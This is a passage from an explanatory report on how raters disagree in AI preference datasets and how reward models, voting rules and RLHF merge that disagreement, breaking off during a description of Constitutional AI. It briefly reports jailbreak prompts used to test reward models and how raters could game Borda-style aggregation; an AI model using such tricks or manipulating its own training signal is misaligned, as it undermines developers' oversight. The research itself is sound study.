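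Kappa, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other, so a larger share of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs had strong preferences on both sides.

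These percentages alone don't show that people have different tastes. With four raters per pair, about half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter even if everyone had the same taste but made a mistake 16% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and found ten reasons why a sensible person might have chosen either response.

| Source of disagreement | What raters could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
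|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which of two reasonable readings of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify declining | 16% | 0% |
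| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline or challenge a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one source of disagreement. In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and both gave sound advice. In a HelpSteer2 pair, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a database, and in the other it printed the prompt a real one would show. Safety hardly appears in HelpSteer2, probably because few of its prompts raise the issue, whereas MultiPref includes prompts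 written to provoke harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences instead of rater mistakes, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of them. Their examples are convincing, but the percentage is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a rater who clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair would appear to prefer brevity. Labeling the causes also required judgment. When three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. They agreed considerably more than the raters did, but still often labeled the same disagreement differently.

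### Firm verdicts on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two responses similar scores when raters disagree about which is better. They used models they had trained for the experiment and two leading existing ones. One of the models they trained, using merged HelpSteer2 labels, scored responses nearly as far apart when raters strongly preferred opposite responses as when they agreed on the better one. It predicted a gap of 1.34 points in the first case and 1.57 in the second, compared with 0.86 for pairs that most raters had called a tie.

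The researchers also tried to use the score gap to detect disputes, assuming that a small gap meant raters were divided. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every standard reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority label didn't help. Models that predicted a range of likely ratings for each response, instead of a single score, learned more about disputes from the same data, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, the improved model predicted which response raters preferred as well as the standard one did.

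AI judges, the language models developers use to compare responses, behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge given a widely used prompt picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed, 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 76.0% of the most strongly contested ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs overall (57.3%) than for pairs on which raters agreed (64.6%), but not for the most contested ones (65.0%).

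A judge can be right to pick a winner when raters diverge. If three of four raters prefer one response, a judge that picks it agrees with most of them, and many diverging pairs probably look like that. The judge's choices also lean in particular directions, which is more worrying. When raters were split between a response that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge favored compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. It also gave higher scores to responses that covered several readings of an unclear request (8.48 out of 10) than to responses that asked the user what they meant (6.94).

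A developer could reasonably adopt either policy. But if it tests its models with such a judge, the judge will reward one policy over the other, even though the raters never agreed on which was better and the company may not have considered the question. In WildBench, a public benchmark built from real conversations, the researchers used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the response that complied every time.

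### The same rater, asked again

Raters seldom judge the same thing twice in preference datasets, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two partial exceptions. In PRISM, some people happened to score identical responses more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and some of the prompts are near-paraphrases of others.

In the most striking case, from PRISM, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied with a standard greeting and an offer of help. One rater scored this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. No opinion about greetings seems to explain all three scores. Another rater gave scores of 89 and 15, on separate occasions, to the same correct answer about whether one can bury a geocache.

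To see how common this was, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of scores | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference across all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

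These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the others, the rater scored two different answers to the same question and may have liked one better. The 56.4% median is close to the rate in a much larger pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, which the researchers matched by prompt similarity, so it likely has the same problem.

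The PluriHarms figure has a different weakness. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so different scores for the two prompts may be sensible.

The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged each to be the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score for this pair also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two wordings, so the differences were not just random variation. Still, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone who knows little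 about reactors could mistake the second request for an engineering question. The pair about executives' degrees at Goldman Sachs is easier to understand, and it produced large differences in only 5% of cases.

### Forty-four contradictions

For a closer look, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. That left 44, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted them by the most likely explanation:

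- Twenty-five (57%) were non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give to questions on which they have no opinion. The greeting is one of these.
- Fourteen (32%) were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second. It could pass for balanced or for evasive.
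- Four (9%) were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the user's message. The same rater had also given it a 1.
- One (2%) looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled, about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

This sample is small and contains only contradictions, so it can't show how often raters lack an opinion, only how the researchers interpreted cases where raters contradicted themselves. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this was nearly inevitable because they defined a non-attitude partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They acknowledge that other people might classify the borderline cases differently.

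The contradictions may also matter less for training than they seem to. A developer loses little if its model learns nothing from ratings of "Hello". The constructed preferences are more concerning because they involve the contested questions on which a developer most wants guidance.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that, for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They defined inconsistency differently, by grouping the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing how widely each person's scores varied within a theme with how widely random sets of that person's scores varied. They then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, so random noise alone does not explain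 the difference between the halves.

A rater's scores can vary widely within a theme without being inconsistent, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. A rater who scores them all at 90 counts as consistent by this measure, while one who carefully tells them apart may not. The stricter raters could therefore be more reliable, as the researchers suggest, or just less likely to distinguish mild prompts from severe ones.

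The 18.6% may combine two separate counts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters drawn from only the more consistent or less consistent half, and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. Seventeen verdicts changed with the more consistent half and eleven with the less consistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the two counts together match the 18.6%, and removing the inconsistent raters alone would change about 11% of verdicts. Removing any half of the raters would presumably change some verdicts, and the researchers don't report a comparison with a random half. The result does show that verdicts from small panels can depend on who is on them.

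Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone wouldn't explain raters' inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, and it varies with wording and content. Age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of it, so a developer could not get rid of it by hiring different people.

Another objection is that such errors average out over thousands of ratings, or that a better statistical model could account for them. The researchers reply that averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, and that missing opinions need different treatment from unstable ones. They would discard ratings from people who have no opinion but might keep those from people whose opinion is unstable, since a person who chooses a response in 75% of contexts does have a weak preference for it. They concede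 that nobody knows how common these problems are in the datasets developers use, or whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. An earlier result gives some reason to doubt that it would. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with others, their reward model did not improve.

### Scores and choices

A developer can ask raters to score each response separately or to choose between two. If people have settled preferences, both methods should favor the same response. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge 500 pairs of responses both ways. In one task, workers scored single responses from 1 to 7. In the other, they picked the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers merged three people's judgments of each pair in each format, and the results from the two formats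 conflicted 59.4% of the time.

Only 14.2% of pairs were reversals, in which the scores favored one response and the direct choice favored the other. In the remaining conflicts, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Each format had a different group of thirteen raters, so no individual contradicted themselves.

The conflict looks smaller still when compared with ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's direct choice with the merged choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the scores and the direct choices agree about 63% of the time. So people using different formats disagreed about as much as people using the same one. Format may still have some effect, because the comparison between formats merged three people's judgments on both sides, which should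 have raised agreement a little.

The next experiment gives better evidence that format matters. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its direct choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. Human raters judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When the raters made direct choices, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When they scored answers one at a time, the model trained on choices lost its advantage, improving the win rate by about 4 points compared with about 5 for the model trained on scores.

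In explanations that the researchers collected for a few pairs of responses, people sometimes used different standards when comparing the responses than when scoring them separately. In one case, people who compared the responses liked the second for being dense and found the first dull, while people who scored them separately marked the second down for its density. Whoever designs the rating screen can therefore influence which quality counts without changing the guidelines.

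### Error, taste, unclear tasks and missing opinions

None of these studies divides the disagreement in a single dataset among all its causes, but together they allow a rough estimate.

Error seems to account for a minority of the disagreement. Mistakes in the responses, which one rater may have missed and another caught, figured in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude the raters' own slips, which Zhang and colleagues had no way to count.

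Unclear tasks account for a similar share, and perhaps more. About a fifth of the diverging pairs had a prompt with two reasonable readings, and the rating task itself can also be unclear. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who judged helpfulness and safety in one combined choice agreed 61.7% of the time, while raters who judged them separately agreed 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Separating the questions removed between an eighth and a fifth of the disagreement. It also moved the decision about how much safety matters relative to helpfulness from the raters to the developer, who had to set the balance during training.

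Discussion may remove much more of the disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed 65% to 80% of the time when they worked alone, depending on difficulty, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that discussion can resolve most disagreements about summaries. But colleagues may also defer to one another, and paid raters who work alone under a time limit don't get to discuss their choices.

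Taste is probably the largest cause of disagreement over everyday requests. Length played a part in about two in five of the pairs on which raters diverged, and format in a fifth to a third. These are upper estimates, because the researchers could see that two responses differed in length but not whether the difference decided anyone's choice.

The share of raters who have no view is the hardest to estimate. It is probably high for greetings and for pairs of nearly equal quality, and low when one answer is plainly wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a developer could start to measure it by repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least twenty other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, the repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 ratings.

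## What a reward model does with disagreement

Training needs one score for each response. When raters disagree, their judgments can be combined at four stages. The developer may discard the items on which raters disagree or settle them by majority vote. Fitting the reward model then reconciles the remaining labels, and reinforcement learning uses the resulting scores to train the model. How the developer handles these stages can change what the model learns, even if every rater's opinion stays the same.

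### Discarding and voting

Developers routinely discard some judgments, as OpenAI did with ties and Anthropic with the weakest preferences. This gives cleaner labels, but it also removes many of the cases that the guidelines don't settle. The reward model will still score such cases later by extrapolating from easier ones.

Discarding contested items is the right thing to do in one setting, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) analyzes. Raters fall into types, each with its own scores, and the developer wants the model to follow the average of those scores. Suppose one type prefers the first of two responses 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and the other prefers it 40% of the time (odds of 2 to 3). If one rater of each type judges the pair, both choose the first response 36% of the time and both choose the second 6% of the time. Those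 odds of 6 to 1 are the product of the two types' odds. Multiplying odds is the same as adding score gaps, so the developer can work out the sum of the two gaps, and hence their average, from the unanimous cases. The paper also proves that no method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, as direct preference optimization does, can both learn the average correctly and use the cases on which the types disagree.

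This works only if the developer knows each rater's type and has raters of every type judge every pair. If three raters of unknown type agree, it may be only because the item was easy.

Majority voting keeps contested items but hides the disagreement, because a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined this with posts that raters had labeled as hateful or merely offensive, and its results suggest that models trained on majority labels become overconfident on the posts that divide raters. The evidence covers one dataset and one kind of model, and the paper only hypothesizes that the same happens in reward models. That hypothesis would fit the findings from earlier sections that reward models strongly favor one response in pairs that divide raters, and that majority voting reduced toxicity less than keeping every rating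 did.

With few raters, the vote may not reflect a majority. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rate each comparison in MultiPref. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagree 50.1% of the time. Each disagreement is a tie, so whoever writes the tie-breaking rule decides about half of the experts' labels.

A developer can instead record what share of raters chose each response and train on that. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model can express such a split only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. A gap of zero can mean that raters don't mind which response they get, or that half of them strongly prefer one and half the other.

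### One ranking from many raters

Where each comparison has a single rater, as in most of InstructGPT's data, the reward model combines the raters' conflicting preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when hidden context varies, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the alternatives. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had.

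This follows from how the scores are fitted. If the model's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over the alternatives, differed from the actual average, adjusting that response's score would reduce the loss. At the best fit, the two averages therefore match for every response. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the exact equation, which includes a small correction for the penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit. All responses are compared with the same alternatives, so a response with a higher average win rate must also have a higher score.

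The theorem has three conditions:

- There are unlimited comparisons, so the win rates are exact.
- Every pair of responses is equally likely to come up. In a more general version, given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, some responses may come up more often than others, and they then count for more in everyone's average.
- The reward model can give each response any score, independently of the rest.

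No real reward model meets the last condition, because it uses the same parameters for every response and must score many that nobody rated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays Dai and Fleisig's related objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model's possible answers are practically endless and change during training. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which training pushes the scores, but a particular reward model's scores may end up elsewhere.

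Suppose 55% of raters prefer response A to B and B to C, while the other 45% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 37% |
| A and C | 55% | 73% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

A's average win rate is 0.55. B's is (0.45 + 1)/2, or 0.725, and C's is (0.45 + 0)/2, or 0.225. The model therefore learns to rank B over A over C, an order that no rater holds. It gives B a lead of 0.53 points over A, which predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when 45% actually would.

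B is a defensible winner because every rater puts it first or second, whereas 45% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as characteristic of the Borda count, which rewards broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics reply that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a starker case, in which three out of five people share a favorite color but the Borda count picks another.

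When C is absent, raters compare only A and B, and A wins 55 to 45. This is harder to defend, because C's presence decided the winner even though no rater changed their mind and C was nobody's favorite. If A and B come up equally often, C only needs to make up more than a tenth of the sampled responses for B to overtake A.

Majority voting gives yet another result. If the developer first settled each pair by a vote of all raters, A would win both of its contests and the model would learn to rank A over B over C. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. But a panel of three randomly chosen raters would pick A over B only 57% of the time, and B would still come first overall. For A to come first, panels would have to favor it more than two thirds of the time, which requires 19 raters per panel.

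### The influence of the sampled responses

The developer decides which responses raters compare, usually by sampling them from its own models. The ranking the reward model learns depends on that sample, so the developer can influence the ranking without changing the guidelines or the workforce.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favored each of the four answers, then compared ways of combining the groups' preferences. Averaging the groups' scores put "not at all likely" first, but the Borda count put the next answer up the scale first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. When the researchers shifted a fifth of the sampling probability among the answers,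 the Borda count's winner changed. They picked this question to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

They also give a constructed example about summary length, one of the most common sources of disagreement among raters. One type of rater strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary narrowly wins even though its average score is the lowest of the three.

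Near-duplicates cause the same trouble. Language models often produce many slightly reworded versions of one answer, and each version counts as a separate opponent. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding such copies can substantially change the scores that standard training produces. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. In a small test with one prompt and language models in place of raters, adding copies changed the reweighted scores much less than the standard ones. The developer has to choose how to measure resemblance, and a measure based on wording could treat "yes, but see a doctor" and "yes, no need to see a doctor" as near-duplicates.

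Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If A's supporters in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop from 0.725 to 0.45, C's would rise to 0.50, and A would win with 0.55. A paid rater is unlikely to manage this, because it requires knowing which other responses are being compared and how everyone else will vote. An organized group of users might manage it if they could see the responses in advance.

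### How training enlarges a narrow lead

The reward model still represents a close decision as a small difference in reward. If raters compare only A and B and split 55 to 45, it gives A a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Reinforcement learning can then multiply the odds of the favored response by e^(lead/β), the formula used earlier for overused words. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, that is a factor of about 55. A model that was equally likely to give either response before training would then give A about 98% of the time.

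According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), training raises the odds among raters to the power 1/β. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

| Penalty weight β | Favored response's share after a 51–49 split | After a 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% |
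| 0.05 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT) | 88% | Over 99.99% |

These figures assume that the starting model gives A and B equally often and that training reaches the optimum, which it may not. If the starting model gave B ten times as often as A, the trained model would give A about 85% of the time at a β of 0.05. With no penalty, the best strategy is to always give the top-scoring response, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

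The steps also compound. In the example with three responses, B's lead of 0.53 becomes a share of more than 99.99% at a β of 0.05. The model would almost never give A, even though most raters prefer A to B.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the responses are for. If 55% of users want A, a model that always gives A satisfies 55% of them. A model that gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies only 50.5%. Always siding with the majority is therefore the better policy for a question with a practical answer. It works less well when someone asks for a range of views or several attempts at a problem. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on how to reduce income inequality, where a model that nearly always gave the most popular answer would misrepresent public opinion. They also point to choices that hardly matter to anyone, such as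 which of two synonyms to use. The model can turn raters' near-indifference into a fixed habit, which may partly explain how a slight preference for certain words became so conspicuous.

Their remedy is to split the penalty into one part that rewards variety and another that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the weight on variety is 1, the model gives responses in proportion to the share of raters who prefer them, apart from the influence of the starting model. In their experiments, however, quality began to fall at high weights, and they got the best results between standard training and full proportionality. The developer would still have to decide how much of the raters' disagreement users should see.

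### When averaging removes noise

The usual defense of this merging is that much disagreement is error, which a good method should remove. That defense is sound if, for example, the 55–45 split came from raters who all slightly prefer A but often misjudge or misclick. A model that gives A 98% of the time then gives everyone what they prefer. Slocum and colleagues accept this and suggest that errors in the data may be one reason quality fell when their models followed the raters' proportions more closely.

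Each rater's opinion of a response can be written as the average opinion plus a personal deviation. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, if the deviations are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as the average opinions do. Deviations caused by tiredness or inattention might come close to meeting this condition.

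The condition fails when the deviation depends on what the response contains. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, is a minor annoyance to most of them and very valuable to a few. On average it does much more good than harm, but it loses most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. More data wouldn't help, because the errors aren't random. They also proved that no method can always recover the average opinion from comparisons alone.

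Averaging also works better for broad questions than for fine ones. *Whose Gold?* found that MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers often favored different responses, yet both groups' choices ranked six language models in the same order because individual disagreements averaged out over 10,461 comparisons. With ten models whose scores are closer together, a similar change of raters would have a 0.86 probability of altering the ranking.

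Some methods go further and try to identify the unreliable raters. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that estimate a reliability value for each rater along with the scores:

chance that rater u prefers i to j = σ( γ_u × (score of i − score of j) )

A rater who chooses at random gets a γ near zero and has almost no influence. This works well for the contractor who told 404 Media that they picked at random. But the formula assumes that there is one correct set of scores. If a rater carefully and consistently holds a minority view, their choices also fit those scores badly, so they get a low γ too.

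Since errors seem to account for a minority of the disagreement over chatbot responses, the defense covers only part of what gets averaged away.

### How much satisfaction merging can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much worse off users can be, on average, because training sees only comparisons. They assume that each user gets a certain satisfaction, or utility, between 0 and 1 from each response, and chooses response x over y with probability

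σ( k × [utility of x − utility of y] )

where k measures how closely choices follow utilities. (They write β for k, which has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) At k = 5, someone who gets everything from one response and nothing from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that training produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

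Their main result is that some loss is unavoidable. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited users. The limit is 1.08 at k = 1 and 2.53 at k = 5. In the latter case, the best possible method might deliver only 39% of the achievable average.

In a population like the one the proof uses, a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response X and nothing from any other response. The rest get nothing from X and 0.1 from every other response. At k = 5, the first group chooses X 99.3% of the time. The second group chooses it 37.8% of the time, because a difference of 0.1 has little effect on their choices. X therefore wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or almost exactly half, of its comparisons. Every other response also wins about half, so the data don't distinguish X from the rest, even though its average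 utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than assigning scores. With no restriction on how far the model may move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about k when k is large, which is twice the minimum, and at most on the order of k². With such a restriction, it can grow exponentially with k. If certain responses tend to appear together in the comparisons, it may have no upper limit. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

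The exponential case arises when raters mostly see comparisons with a response that the model is hardly allowed to give. The scores of the other responses then reflect how they did against that one and are a poor guide to how they compare with each other. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get if the comparisons come from the starting model, which is closer to ordinary practice. Their bounds are also for worst-case populations, so typical losses may be far smaller.

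Nash learning is not always the better choice, even though it has the better guarantee. In the A, B, C example, it would always give A, because A beats both B and C, and 45% of raters would get the response they like least.

The analysis also shows that inconsistency can be useful. If A's supporters barely preferred it to B, they would sometimes choose B, and A's 55% would shrink. When people always choose the option they prefer, comparisons contain no information about how strongly they prefer it.

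### When several answers are acceptable

All of these results start from comparisons, in which a rater must pick one answer over another. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked raters which answers they would accept. They collected posts and podcast transcripts from Malaysian websites and used the recurring topics to write prompts about religion, language, work and other matters on which Malaysians differ. Three language models answered every prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants from several ethnic groups then marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all three answers or none. Three randomly assigned participants judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts in the final dataset, giving 963 ratings.

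On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority (two or more of the three participants). Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard at least one other that a majority had also accepted. On one prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

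Picking one winner also changed which answers looked popular. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts, those in B on 36 and those in C on 14, but counting every answer with majority support gives nearly equal totals of 79, 80 and 73. A's lead depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

The 79% follows from how often participants accepted answers, and isn't by itself evidence of shared cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%. If each acceptance were an independent draw at that rate, an answer would get at least two of three acceptances 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of shared perspectives, though the researchers present only a few examples.

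In the study, people who could accept more than one answer did so in 70% of cases, which a forced choice would have hidden. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A real one would give a high score to an answer that won many comparisons, even if another scored slightly higher. Most of the loss they describe would come later, when reinforcement learning trains the AI to give the slightly higher-scoring answer almost every time.

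### Methods that keep more of the disagreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to merge raters' judgments less, or to merge them later. With any of them, the developer must still decide whose judgments count and by how much.

| Method | What it keeps | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward model | The range of judgments about each response | How much to penalize a wide range |
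| Jury learning | A prediction of each rater's judgment | Who sits on the jury, and in what proportions |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Separate scores for each group of raters | The groups, and how to compare their scores |
| Rater-specific reward models | Each rater's own ranking | A voting rule, and whose votes to count |
| Groupwise learning | A guarantee for each group of users | Which groups to name in advance |

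A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for a response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two versions on Anthropic's data, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which for the models. The models explained less of the variation in the combined data than in either half, a sign that their predictions reflected the conflict. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of them. The better of the two distributional models did so for 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by the lowest 1% of its predicted range, but for 32.1% when they used the average of the range. The improvement therefore came from judging responses cautiously,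 which the predicted range made possible. Judging by the lowest 1% gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes a response most, which is sensible for dangerous requests but might produce very timid answers about politics.

Comparisons alone also don't determine the scale of these ranges because, as Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every average and every spread leaves all predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels to each response, which record whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. In their tests, other reward models or AI judges supplied these labels, so no human rater set the standards.

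Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts how each individual rater would judge an item, then lets the developer choose which raters make up the jury. A developer could decide, for example, that half the jurors who judge insults about a group should belong to it. This makes the weighting explicit, but it requires knowing who gave each rating and something about them, so whoever prepares a dataset without that information rules the method out. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that its dataset lacks the information jury learning needs, and *Whose Gold?* reports that HelpSteer2 comes with merged scores and no rater identities.

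MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, estimates separate scores for groups of raters and trains the model to do as well as possible by the group that fares worst. Deciding which group that is is difficult because only the gaps between a group's scores have meaning. Suppose one group scores A at 3 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 3 to all of the second group's scores leaves its gaps unchanged, but the lowest score is then 3 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. The average favors A both times. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, only averages, weighted or not, avoid this problem, and they argue for equal weights. Even with equal weights, raters who choose more consistently have more influence on the average because the gaps between their scores are larger.

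Rater-specific models delay merging raters' preferences the longest. In a simulation, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses 20 comparisons from each rater to estimate how much that rater cares about six moral values, then combines the resulting models by vote. It tries four voting rules, which can produce different winners. With the raters from the A, B, C example, the Borda count would pick B, while plurality, instant runoff and Copeland would pick A. Shirali and colleagues note that separate models are expensive to train and store.

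Conflicting preferences need less merging if different users can get different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses information a chatbot already has about its users, such as settings and saved memories, to sort them into groups that may overlap. Its method gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and needs only one comparison per user. The number of users required rises slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

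They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Learning one policy for everybody was therefore worse for the worst-off group than serving coffees at random. The researchers picked the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and the guarantee covers only groups named before training.

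## What changes when AI judges, rubrics or user votes replace paid raters

The merging methods described so far all start from ratings that people gave. Developers can now get a reward without paying anyone to compare two answers. A language model can judge answers against written principles or grade them on a specialist's list of criteria, a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right, and users can vote. Whether paid raters still matter for newer models depends on where each method gets its standard of a good answer.

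### From a written principle to a preference label

Constitutional AI is the best-known form of AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic from 16 short principles, without any human labels for harm. They began with a model that Anthropic had trained on raters' comparisons to be helpful only. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticize and rewrite its reply, and the new version advised against the idea. They did this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers.

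The preference labels come from the next stage:

1. The fresh model writes two responses, A and B, to a prompt meant to provoke harm.
2. A second model, the judge, gets the prompt, both responses and one randomly drawn principle. One of the principles asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
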